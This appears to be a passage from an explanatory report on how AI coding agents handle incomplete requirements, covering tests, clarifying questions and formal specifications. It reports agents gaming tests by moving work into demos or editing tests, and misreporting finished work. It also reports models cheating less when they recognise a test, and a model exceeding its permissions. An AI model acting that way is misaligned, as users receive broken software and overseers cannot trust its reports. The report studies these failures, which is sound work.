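The comparison between working with and without the tests has another weakness. For the runs without them, the researchers wrote the demos themselves and made them call the library, so the audit could not have found a part of the library that the demo bypassed. The audit could have found missing parts, but it recorded none. According to a note in the appendix, however, one of these libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation. The agents that used the tests had to build their own demos, so they could put code there instead of in the library. The experiment still shows that an agent can pass sound tests without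 delivering what the instructions explicitly asked for.

### Three failures behind a passing score

The DevIntent solutions that returned unsorted lists also passed their tests and disappointed the user, but in their case the reason was that nobody had told the models to sort. The table uses column resizing as an example to show how that failure differs from two others.

| Failure | What the agent does | Example |
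|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | It does what the request and the tests call for, but the user also wanted something that neither mentions | The columns resize, but return to their old widths when the page reloads, and the user wanted the new widths kept |
| Building to the test | It passes sound tests in a way that sacrifices something the request does mention | The columns resize in the demo, but an application that uses the library can't resize them |
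| Reward hacking | It gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the task | The program recognises the test and reports the expected width without resizing anything |

These failures call for different remedies. When an agent passes the tests honestly but the software still fails the user, somebody has to discover the missing requirement. When an agent builds to the test, the requirement is in the request, so a reviewer can find the failure by comparing the product with the request. To address reward hacking, developers also have to protect the tests or detect when an agent has exploited them.

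Ma and colleagues separate building to the test from reward hacking because their tests were sound. A correct library passes all 222, and the agents could not read the test code to look for weaknesses. But the distinction is not always sharp. If a demo can pass in place of a library, the tests have a gap, and in one run GPT-5.5 wrote that it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it was deliberately building only what the tests could check. Several agents, however, ended by describing a complete library that they had not delivered, which points to a simpler lack of understanding. The researchers consider both explanations.

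### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Reward hacking is hard to count in ordinary tasks because a program that passes by exploiting the tests gets the same score as one that works. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that have no honest solution. It takes tasks from an existing benchmark and changes the tests to contradict the description. In one task, the agent has to count the whole numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. The right answer for one range is 2, but the altered test expects 3.

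In the main experiments, the instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are wrong. An agent can pass only by breaking those instructions, so the share of tasks it passes is its *cheating rate*. Some agents changed the tests, while others wrote code that behaved differently during tests than in ordinary use.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the impossible tasks made from SWE-bench by altering one expected answer, but on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles altered in the same way. On puzzles with two contradictory tests, a strict instruction to stop and report the problem reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, though OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, the same instruction reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

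The loosest instructions told the agents to pass all the tests, which they could not do honestly. But GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles even when Zhong and colleagues left that phrase out. The benchmark measures what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly, so its rates do not apply to everyday work, where they usually can.

#### Rates reported in 2026

Newer models cheat less on some of these measures, but the available figures come from different tests. *Section 4a* is an online summary of a system card (a developer's report on the testing of a model) that Anthropic published in April 2026. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

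Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports on cheating during training. In a large group of coding tasks, the model obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task, and earned a reward for it, in about 0.06% of attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Unrewarded attempts to cheat were far more common. An AI judge flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of cases for all the models compared, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. These figures cannot be compared with ImpossibleBench's because a training task usually has an honest solution.

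The same system card reports a worse result for training tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. About half of these training environments rewarded some form of cheating or left an opportunity for it. Anthropic had tested them beforehand, but with older models too weak to find some of the exploits. On new tasks of this kind, Mythos 5.1 cheated about 15% of the time.

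Cheating can make a measurement almost useless. In June, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its standard set-up. METR was trying to estimate the longest software task the model could complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

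OpenAI later compared this model with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards of the released product, exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none. The evaluation measured whether the models exceeded their permissions, not whether they exploited tests, so it does not give a cheating rate for Astra.

A low cheating rate may also depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a task designed to tempt agents to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple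 of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but if the result holds, tests that a model can recognise will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

### Goodhart's law and the three specifications

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a test of column resizing is a reasonable measure of a library as long as programmers pass it by making resizing work. An agent that works directly towards passing the test may find another way to pass it, and passing is then weaker evidence that resizing works.

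Eight of the Microsoft runs scored exactly 222. Every part of the library was connected in four of them, but one part was bypassed in another, and three parts were bypassed or missing in the other three. The score did not show which of these libraries a programmer could use.

The same thing can happen during training, before a user gives the agent any task. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a *grader* scores each attempt, and the training process makes behaviour that scores well more likely. For coding tasks, the grader may be a set of tests. In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three specifications that can come apart when people build an AI system:

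- The *ideal specification* describes the system that its designers wish for. For a coding agent, this might be one that delivers what each user needs.
- The *design specification* is what the designers actually use to build the system, such as a rule that rewards the agent when its code passes the tests.
- The *revealed specification* is the description that best fits what the system does in practice. An agent that moves the library's work into the demo might reveal an aim of getting the tests to pass by any convenient route.

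In Jackson's terms, the ideal specification is closer to a requirement than to a specification. A difference between the ideal and the design specification makes reward hacking possible. The ICLR workshop description *Safe Machine Learning*, which uses a related classification by Ortega and colleagues, attributes reward hacking to discrepancies between the reward designers specify and the one they intend.

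Writing a better reward rule does not always close this gap. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that some of what users intend may have no simple formal statement, in which case a system would have to learn it from data. Even when the reward seems right, an agent can learn a different goal from the one the reward was designed to teach. In a well-known example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right, because that had led to the coin during training.

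To observe such differences, researchers need a measure that the agent is not working towards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small simulated worlds in which the agent receives a reward, while a separate performance measure, hidden from the agent, records whether it behaved as intended. Hidden tests and the Microsoft library audit provide the same kind of separate measure for software.

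### How training affected o3

An agent that aims to please its grader and an agent that aims to do the task behave alike whenever the grader rewards the task done properly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour. Their method has three steps:

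1. Write artificial documents which state that the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and that users or developers prefer the opposite. Write a second set with these preferences exchanged.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies acquire opposite beliefs.
3. Give both copies the same task. If each tends to do what it believes the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

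It would be easier to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe it, or might realise it is being tested and behave as it thinks the researchers want.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one training run. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Some of the documents concerned harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and developers, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training.

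In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

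The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Telling it that the grader rewarded task completion therefore changed little, but telling it that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest most of the time. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a version of it trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader had an average effect of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

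These results may explain why GPT-5.5 focused on the tests even when the instructions told it not to treat them as the goal. During training, working out what the grader rewards helps on many different tasks, so a model may learn to do it everywhere. This explanation is unproven. The experiment used unfinished versions of an older model, the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and Ma and colleagues did not investigate how training had affected their agents.

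Evidence from another company is less clear. Anthropic counted how often its models' written reasoning mentioned a grader when the prompt had not. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, this happened in most of the longer attempts at coding tasks, and the rate rose little during training. But a model can reason about a grader without trying to exploit it, or try to satisfy one without mentioning it, so a nearly steady rate does not rule out the change that Højmark and colleagues found in o3.

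Developers can reduce the problem by repairing or removing training tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic says it is doing this, but that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

### The case for letting agents see the tests

Hiding the grading tests from agents while they work would prevent much of this. In ImpossibleBench, it reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also made the agents worse at the original, possible tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance. It also stopped them from cheating by editing the tests, though some still cheated in other ways.

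In the Microsoft experiment, agents scored about 170 on average without the tests and about 222 in the 11 runs that used them. The gain amounts to around 52 behaviours that a person using the table might notice were missing. Four of the Claude runs passed every test and kept all four parts of the library connected, so access to the tests does not force an agent to neglect the library. On these two measures, those four runs did better than any run without the tests.

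Some of the improvement came from extra effort. Claude worked for 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them, running the tests 35 to 114 times. An agent told to spend three hours checking its work in a browser might also have found many of the missing behaviours. But in these runs the agents stopped early when they had no failures to fix.

A developer can keep the tests visible and add a check for whatever they leave out. For this library, the check could be the ablation itself, failing the demo if it still works with the library disabled. Checking only that the demo imports something from the library would be too weak, because in one GPT-5.5 run the demo imported the library's data type definitions for row selection but selected rows with its own code. A developer can add such a check only for a requirement somebody has thought of, and an agent that sees the new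 check may write code just to pass it too.

Giving the agent an acceptable alternative to passing can also help. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by reporting that it needed human attention. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. An agent also has to notice that something is wrong before it can use this option. In the Microsoft runs, the tests did not conflict with the request, so an agent that looked only at the test results would have had no problem to report.

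## Asking the user and inferring what was meant

A developer or agent with an incomplete request can guess what the user meant, look for evidence, or ask. For the shop's retry module, guessing means assuming that a payment which timed out did not go through. Looking for evidence means reading the shop's request logs, and asking means messaging the owner and waiting for a reply. Guessing takes no work at the time and searching takes the agent some work, but asking takes up the user's attention, which users usually hoped to save by handing over the task.

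### When a question is worth its cost

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, hold that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of getting it. They count three costs: the interruption, the delay, and the user's loss of confidence in an agent that asks too much. A simple version of the rule is

ask if p × c > q

where p is the chance that the answer would change the work, c is the cost of the error if the agent goes ahead with its best guess, and q is the cost of the question. Suppose that a question costs the user five minutes in all. The figures in these three cases are invented.

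| What the agent is unsure of | p | c (minutes) | p × c | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order of a list that the user is about to read | 40% | 3 | 1.2 | No |
| The date format in a file that another program will read | 20% | 60 | 12 | Yes |
| Which of two servers is "the old one", before deleting it | 2% | 2,400 | 48 | Yes |

The agent is most likely to be wrong about the list, but the user will see the mistake at once and can fix it in three minutes. The agent is almost certain about which server to delete, but it should still ask because a mistake would take a working week to repair. A question becomes worthwhile when the agent's chance of being wrong reaches q/c, which is about 8% for the date format and 0.2% for the server.

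Evidence can lower p enough to make a question unnecessary. If the agent opens the other program and finds that it accepts only one date format, it doesn't need to ask the user which format to use.

The rule assumes that the user knows the answer. If the user answers correctly with probability a and otherwise says "I don't know", the condition becomes a × p × c > q. With a at 30%, asking about the date format saves an expected 3.6 minutes, which is less than q, so the question is no longer worth asking. The shop owner could not have said whether the timed-out payments had gone through, and agents face the same problem in the TiGanEval tasks. A user who gives a confident but wrong answer does more harm than one who admits not knowing.

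The agent must also estimate p, and a badly mistaken agent may detect no uncertainty. If it puts the chance of a wrong date format at 2% when the true figure is 20%, it calculates an expected loss of 1.2 minutes and does not ask, and the user loses 12 minutes on average.

### What asking added on paid jobs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The test of each agent went like this:

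1. The agent reads the client's incomplete request, inspects the files supplied with it, and asks as many questions as it likes. It may not start coding.
2. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and answers from the complete requirements. A supervisor, also GPT-5.6 Luna, checks each reply before the agent sees it.
3. The agent decides when to stop asking, then builds the software alone. It passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test.
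4. A separate run, starting from the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wants. Keeping it separate stops those questions from giving the builder hints.

GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, the most of the nine models, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. With only 100 tasks, these differences are too small to rank the three reliably, and GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage because it helped write the tasks and tests.

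Li and colleagues measured the effect of the questions by running two cheaper models with no client to ask, and again with the complete requirements given at the start.

| | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
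| GLM-5.3 Flash: requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

Each task has about five requirements, so an agent that misses one in six fails about half of its tasks. Asking questions made a large difference, but the agents stopped too early. They could ask as many questions as they wanted, yet in typical conversations the nine models had fully drawn out only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they chose to start coding. They inferred some of the others from partial answers and the supplied files.

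The benchmark's client is probably more reliable than a human one. The supervisor sent back 561 of the client's 4,418 replies, and 46% of those went from wrong to right, so without it about 6% of the client's answers would have misled the agent. Human clients have no supervisor, and they also change their minds, whereas the benchmark's requirements were fixed.

#### Told and still wrong

An agent can get a requirement wrong even after being told it. Of the hidden requirements that the client had disclosed in full, the models later described 2.8% to 6.4% incorrectly and another 2.4% to 14.9% incompletely.

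Models explained other requirements correctly but wrote code that didn't meet them. In one task, the software had to report an error if the historical data it received was malformed, but return an empty result if the data was valid and contained nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna explained this rule correctly, but its program began by converting whatever it received into a list. That turned an empty input of the wrong type into a valid empty list, so the program returned an empty result instead of an error. Across the nine models, 6% to 8% of all requirements had a correct explanation and a failing program.

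In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users described 74 tasks in their own words to agents that operate a web browser. The agents met 44% of the requirements on average, compared with 69% when they received the original instructions. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user mentioned but still got something wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely because the user had never mentioned a requirement.

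### Gaps that agents do not notice

Agents in SWE-Clar are told to clarify the request before they start. Most users give no such instruction, so the agent has to notice for itself that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks, half of them changes to software projects and half database queries. Human annotators gave each task three to five gaps, such as a missing value, a vague term or two conflicting instructions. A query might have to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. The answers appear nowhere in the project and are too hard to guess, so the agent can get them only by asking a tool that simulates a knowledgeable colleague.

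Four models passed between 75% and 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when the gaps were filled in. When they had to decide whether to ask, they passed between 4% and 24%. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14%. On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 37%.

An agent needs to find every gap, not just most of them. If it has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it has a 14% chance of finding all four in one attempt and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude's actual score on the database tasks was 39%.

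When the two GPT models failed, they were mostly working from wrong beliefs and seldom saw anything to ask about, so having the tool barely changed their behaviour. Claude more often recognised the difficulty. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed under alignment, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work without asking.

Agents also find gaps by inspecting the files and data they work with. When Claude could read a database task's description and ask questions but could not open the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. In SWE-Clar, however, letting agents mix questions with coding lowered the share of tasks passed from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. SWE-Clar suggests that the agents may have confused old assumptions with newer answers, but did not test this. The two results are compatible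 because SWE-Clar's agents could inspect the files before they asked. Reading the project before asking seems to help, but building on a guess and asking afterwards does not.

#### Ordering an agent to ask

Developers could require the model to ask a question. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shortened versions of the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified. Without the requirement, the models almost never asked anything. When required to ask, they improved their results by up to 74% over working from the shortened report alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its score on the full reports.

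Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not help it in PersonaCUABench, where it met 43.4% of requirements without the rule and 42.1% with it. The difference from Ambig-SWE probably lies in how much missing information there was to recover. Ambig-SWE removed much of the detail from every report, so almost any sensible question would turn up something useful. In PersonaCUABench, most of the losses came after the agent had heard the requirement, and only 24% of agents' questions in the main experiment concerned something the user had left out.

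Encouraging an agent to ask questions can also make it ask indiscriminately. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues mixed full reports with shortened ones and told the models that questions were critical to success, Llama 3.1 asked about 93% of the full reports, which needed no questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked about either kind. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, asking about 82% of the shortened reports and 3% of the full ones. These models are now old, but the test is still good because it counts both needless questions and failures to ask necessary ones.

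HiL-Bench handles the same problem with a score called Ask-F1. *Recall* is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that concern a gap. The score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its F1 score is only 14.5%.

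Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. Both its questions and its pass rate improved on tasks it had not seen. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, although each test used only 30 tasks.

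If only the points for single questions count, asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a gap is above 25%, since 0.25 × 0.3 equals 0.75 × 0.1. The threshold is the same whether the question is about a sort order or about deleting a server. A model trained this way learns to notice gaps, but the reward doesn't account for how much harm an error would do.

### Better questions, and fewer of them

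The burden on the user depends on what the agent asks as well as how often. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small model that only writes questions, and passed the answers to a separate coding agent. They rewarded questions that the user could answer and that sought the kinds of information most closely associated with success. On 250 incomplete problem reports, the results were:

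| Who wrote the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. A larger share of its questions were about exactly what had gone wrong, such as requests for an error message or a screenshot, which users can supply because they have seen them. A user can share a stack trace (the list of program steps that led to an error), but a question like "What is the middleware execution order?" is about something inside the program that most users have never looked at.

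When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. Clutter may be part of the reason, but GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable about as often as the weakened model's and still raised the success rate to 29.6%, so something else must have contributed. "Answerable" here also means only that the full report contained the answer, and a real user may know more or less than they wrote.

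An agent can ask the user fewer questions if it first finds out what it can on its own. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking and needed about four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder asked right away, including about details it could have found in the code, and needed six questions to get about the same amount of information.

Asking the user more questions brings diminishing gains. In one *LHAW* experiment, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user and counted how many questions it asked over 300 runs.

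| What the agent knew about the user | Questions | Gain in task progress |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing in particular | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, but the next 80 questions added only 2.3. The agent also chose fairly well when to ask. It asked about once per run when the missing information was essential and the user was waiting, and about once in five runs when it could infer the information and the user was busy. So a model can take into account how much a question would inconvenience the user if someone gives it that information.

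Models differ widely in how often they ask the user for missing information. On tasks from SWE-Bench Pro with details removed, GPT-5.2 asked something in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But on a set of tasks that required various online tools, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points, and Claude asked fewer questions. How often an agent asks is therefore not enough to show whether it is wasting the user's time or using good judgement.

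### Inferring without exceeding the request

Many agents work with nobody available to answer questions, so they depend on what they can infer. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave agents 163 tasks from 31 software projects, with the original users' requests and no one to ask. The agents solved 31.5% on average. They most often failed because they misunderstood or overlooked a requirement, which accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Some of those requirements may have been impossible to infer, because the researchers worked them out partly from the developers' finished solution and the discussion around it.

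One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. A user complained that it removed spaces from the start and end of values in tab-separated files, even with that option switched off. The developers wanted to fix this for tab-separated files only and leave the handling of comma-separated files unchanged. An agent that noticed similar code for both formats might reasonably infer that the user wanted consistent behaviour, and change both. It would then have altered the results for people using comma-separated files, which nobody had asked for.

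Looking past the user's literal words can thus save an agent from a mistake, but it can also lead it to do more than the user wanted. Agents in the operations tasks described earlier often changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives a simple example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

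Evidence that a user wants something doesn't show that they have allowed it. The shop's logs would justify a retry module that checks whether the earlier payment succeeded. If the logs also showed that customers had already paid twice, the owner would very likely want to refund them, but an agent that sent the refunds itself would be spending the shop's money based on an inference. It could instead report the double charges and let the owner decide.

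A badly designed test can even penalise this restraint. In one PersonaCUABench task, the original instruction was to send a freelancer an offer, but the simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything went out. The agent prepared the offer and stopped. The user rated the result five out of five, but the automatic check recorded a failure. In 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the agent had stopped as the user had asked. A model trained against such a check would learn to send the offer before the user had confirmed the price.

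#### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping" among the defaults. The October 2025 version has more guidance for models that take actions, including to reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask about them as appropriate. This resembles the rule p × c > q, with the model left to judge p and c.

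According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself instead of asking about all of them, "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". A wrong guess about which files to delete has many more side effects than a wrong guess about the layout of a draft.

Anthropic trains its models on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have and has final authority over its other guidance. Anthropic says it chose to explain its reasons to its models "rather than merely specify what we want them to do", because a model that applies rules mechanically can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. It keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours, where being predictable and testable matters more. Like a user giving instructions, Anthropic cannot list every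 case in advance, so it relies on the model to work out what an instruction is for.

These documents describe intended behavior, which the models do not always follow. In HiL-Bench, models from both companies did not ask about most of the gaps in the software tasks.

### How much to write down first

Users can avoid many questions by writing a detailed specification before the agent starts. Some developers think this is now a waste of effort, according to an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly. They think a user should give the model a rough goal, let it explore, and fix what comes back.

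Short requests have advantages. The agent can start work at once, so users who decide the details only after seeing a first version get one sooner. Models also follow long lists of requirements less reliably, and a detailed specification can go out of date. If an old design document describes code that no longer exists, the agent may try to follow both the document and the current code.

The O'Reilly article, which argues for more specification in most cases, replies that short requests only shift the work to reviewing. Someone has to read each version, decide whether it is what they wanted, explain what is wrong and check again. A person doing this gets tired, but a written test makes the same check every time. When people wrote all the code, they worked slowly enough for colleagues to notice a vague requirement, but an agent can build a large program from one in a morning. The danger grows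 when several agents work in sequence, because each one treats the previous agent's misunderstanding as fact.

SWE-Clar seems to support the case for detailed requests. GPT-5.6 Luna did much better when given complete requirements than when it asked questions, and better when it asked them beforehand than along the way. But the researchers had settled every requirement before the test began, so no client could learn anything from seeing a first version, the main benefit that supporters of short requests claim. The original Upwork conversations are more informative on this point. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, but the records don't show when coding began or how many of these later requirements the client could have stated at the start.

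The rule for asking questions also applies to deciding which details to put in the request. A detail is worth writing down if the chance that the agent would get it wrong, multiplied by the time a correction would take, exceeds the time needed to write it. Suppose writing down a detail takes two minutes. If the agent would get it right 95% of the time and a correction takes ten minutes, leaving it out loses half a minute on average, so the user should leave it out. If the agent would get it right half the time and a correction takes 30 minutes, leaving it out loses 15 minutes on average, so the user should write it down. These estimates hold only if the user notices the error. An error that reaches customers does far more harm, so users should write down details that are hard to check by looking at the result, even when the agent will probably guess them.

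How much to specify therefore depends on the work. The O'Reilly article recommends detailed, testable criteria for predictable jobs, such as converting data between formats, and for handoffs between agents. For exploratory work, it recommends specifying limits instead of results: what must be true, what must not happen, and which decisions need a person. For a small task, it says a goal, a few examples and clear acceptance criteria are enough.

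Agents can also reduce the work of writing a specification. The article suggests having one agent draft the smallest specification that would let another do the job safely, listing its assumptions, edge cases and open questions. A different agent then looks for ways a program could satisfy the draft and still violate the user's intent. Some teams also write parts of the specification in a form that a computer can check. In either case, the user reviews a list of assumptions instead of writing one, which is quicker and may reveal something they had not considered. The review still depends on what the user knows. A shop owner would probably approve the assumption that "a payment that times out has not gone through", even though such a payment may have gone through.

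## Formal specifications and proofs

A *formal specification* describes what a program must do in a mathematical language precise enough for a computer to check. Developers can try to prove that the program meets the specification with a chain of logical steps from one to the other. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step. A machine-checked proof shows that the program meets the specification on every input that the proof's assumptions cover, while tests show this only for the inputs somebody tried.

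For nearly a decade, a search function in Java's standard library failed on very large lists because the sum of two positions could be too big for the program to store. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues note in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that no test had used a list that long. A proof that accounted for the limit on the size of stored numbers would have exposed the fault.

AI is making proofs much easier to get, so more depends on choosing the right thing to prove. Amrollahi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that passed the tests on 142 of 189 small tasks, but could prove only 29 of them correct. By September 2026, Anthropic had announced a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

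Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, a programming language and proof checker, spent two months in early 2026 using Claude Code to build a verified version of the compression library zlib. The main theorem, given in the slides *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), is that compressing and then decompressing any input under 1 GiB returns the original exactly. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. Lean (2026) reports that the new library also passed a test suite, which a compressor that did nothing would presumably have failed.

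### What a specification of sorting needs

Suppose a user wants to sort a list of numbers from smallest to largest. A natural specification is that the output is in order:

output[i] ≤ output[i + 1] for every position i except the last

If a specification for sorting requires only that no neighbouring items be in the wrong order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no neighbouring items. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on ways of specifying software, uses the same property to show how a tool can check a sorting function on thousands of random lists, and this program would pass every one of those checks.

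The specification also has to connect the output to the input. Let count(v, L) be the number of times the value v appears in the list L. The missing condition is that the output contains the same elements as the input:

count(v, output) = count(v, input) for every value v

The table shows what happens with the input [2, 1]. The middle specification is a looser version that requires the same values but not the same number of each.

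| Output | In order | In order, same values | In order, same values equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 1] | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 1] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 7] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 2, 2] | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The full specification allows exactly one output for each list of numbers, but it can still be wrong for a particular user. Someone who wanted the largest number first would consider [2, 1] correct, and a proof would guarantee that the program never returns it for this input.

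### Lahiri's range of specifications

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri argues that AI should help users turn what they mean into specifications that a computer can check. These specifications range from single examples to complete descriptions. In most of the examples below, a user asks to remove duplicates and wants every repeated value gone.

| Form | Example | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
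| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | Every value in the output appears exactly once in the input | Checks the condition each time the program runs |
| Logical contract | The same condition, in a language such as Dafny that supports proofs | Tries to prove the condition for all inputs |
| Specialised language | A full description of a network message format | Generates the program from the description |

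Developers can choose a form of specification according to how reliable the software has to be. A few tests aimed at the ambiguous points of a request take little effort to write. At the other extreme, the 3DGen system has used AI to turn written internet standards into full descriptions of 20 message formats, from which another tool generates provably correct programs for reading the messages.

In Lahiri's view, only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right, whatever form it takes. Researchers have tried to make that judgement easier by testing specifications automatically and by asking users about well-chosen examples.

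### Testing the specification itself

A specification can be wrong because it rejects right outputs or because it accepts wrong ones. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it accepts the right outputs and *complete* if it rejects the wrong ones. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, describes a way to test for both before anyone has written the program:

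1. Take an input and its right output from a set of tests, and check that the specification accepts the pair.
2. Alter the output, for example by dropping an element or changing a number, and check that the specification now rejects it.
3. Divide the number of altered outputs that the specification rejects by the total number of altered outputs. This is its completeness score.

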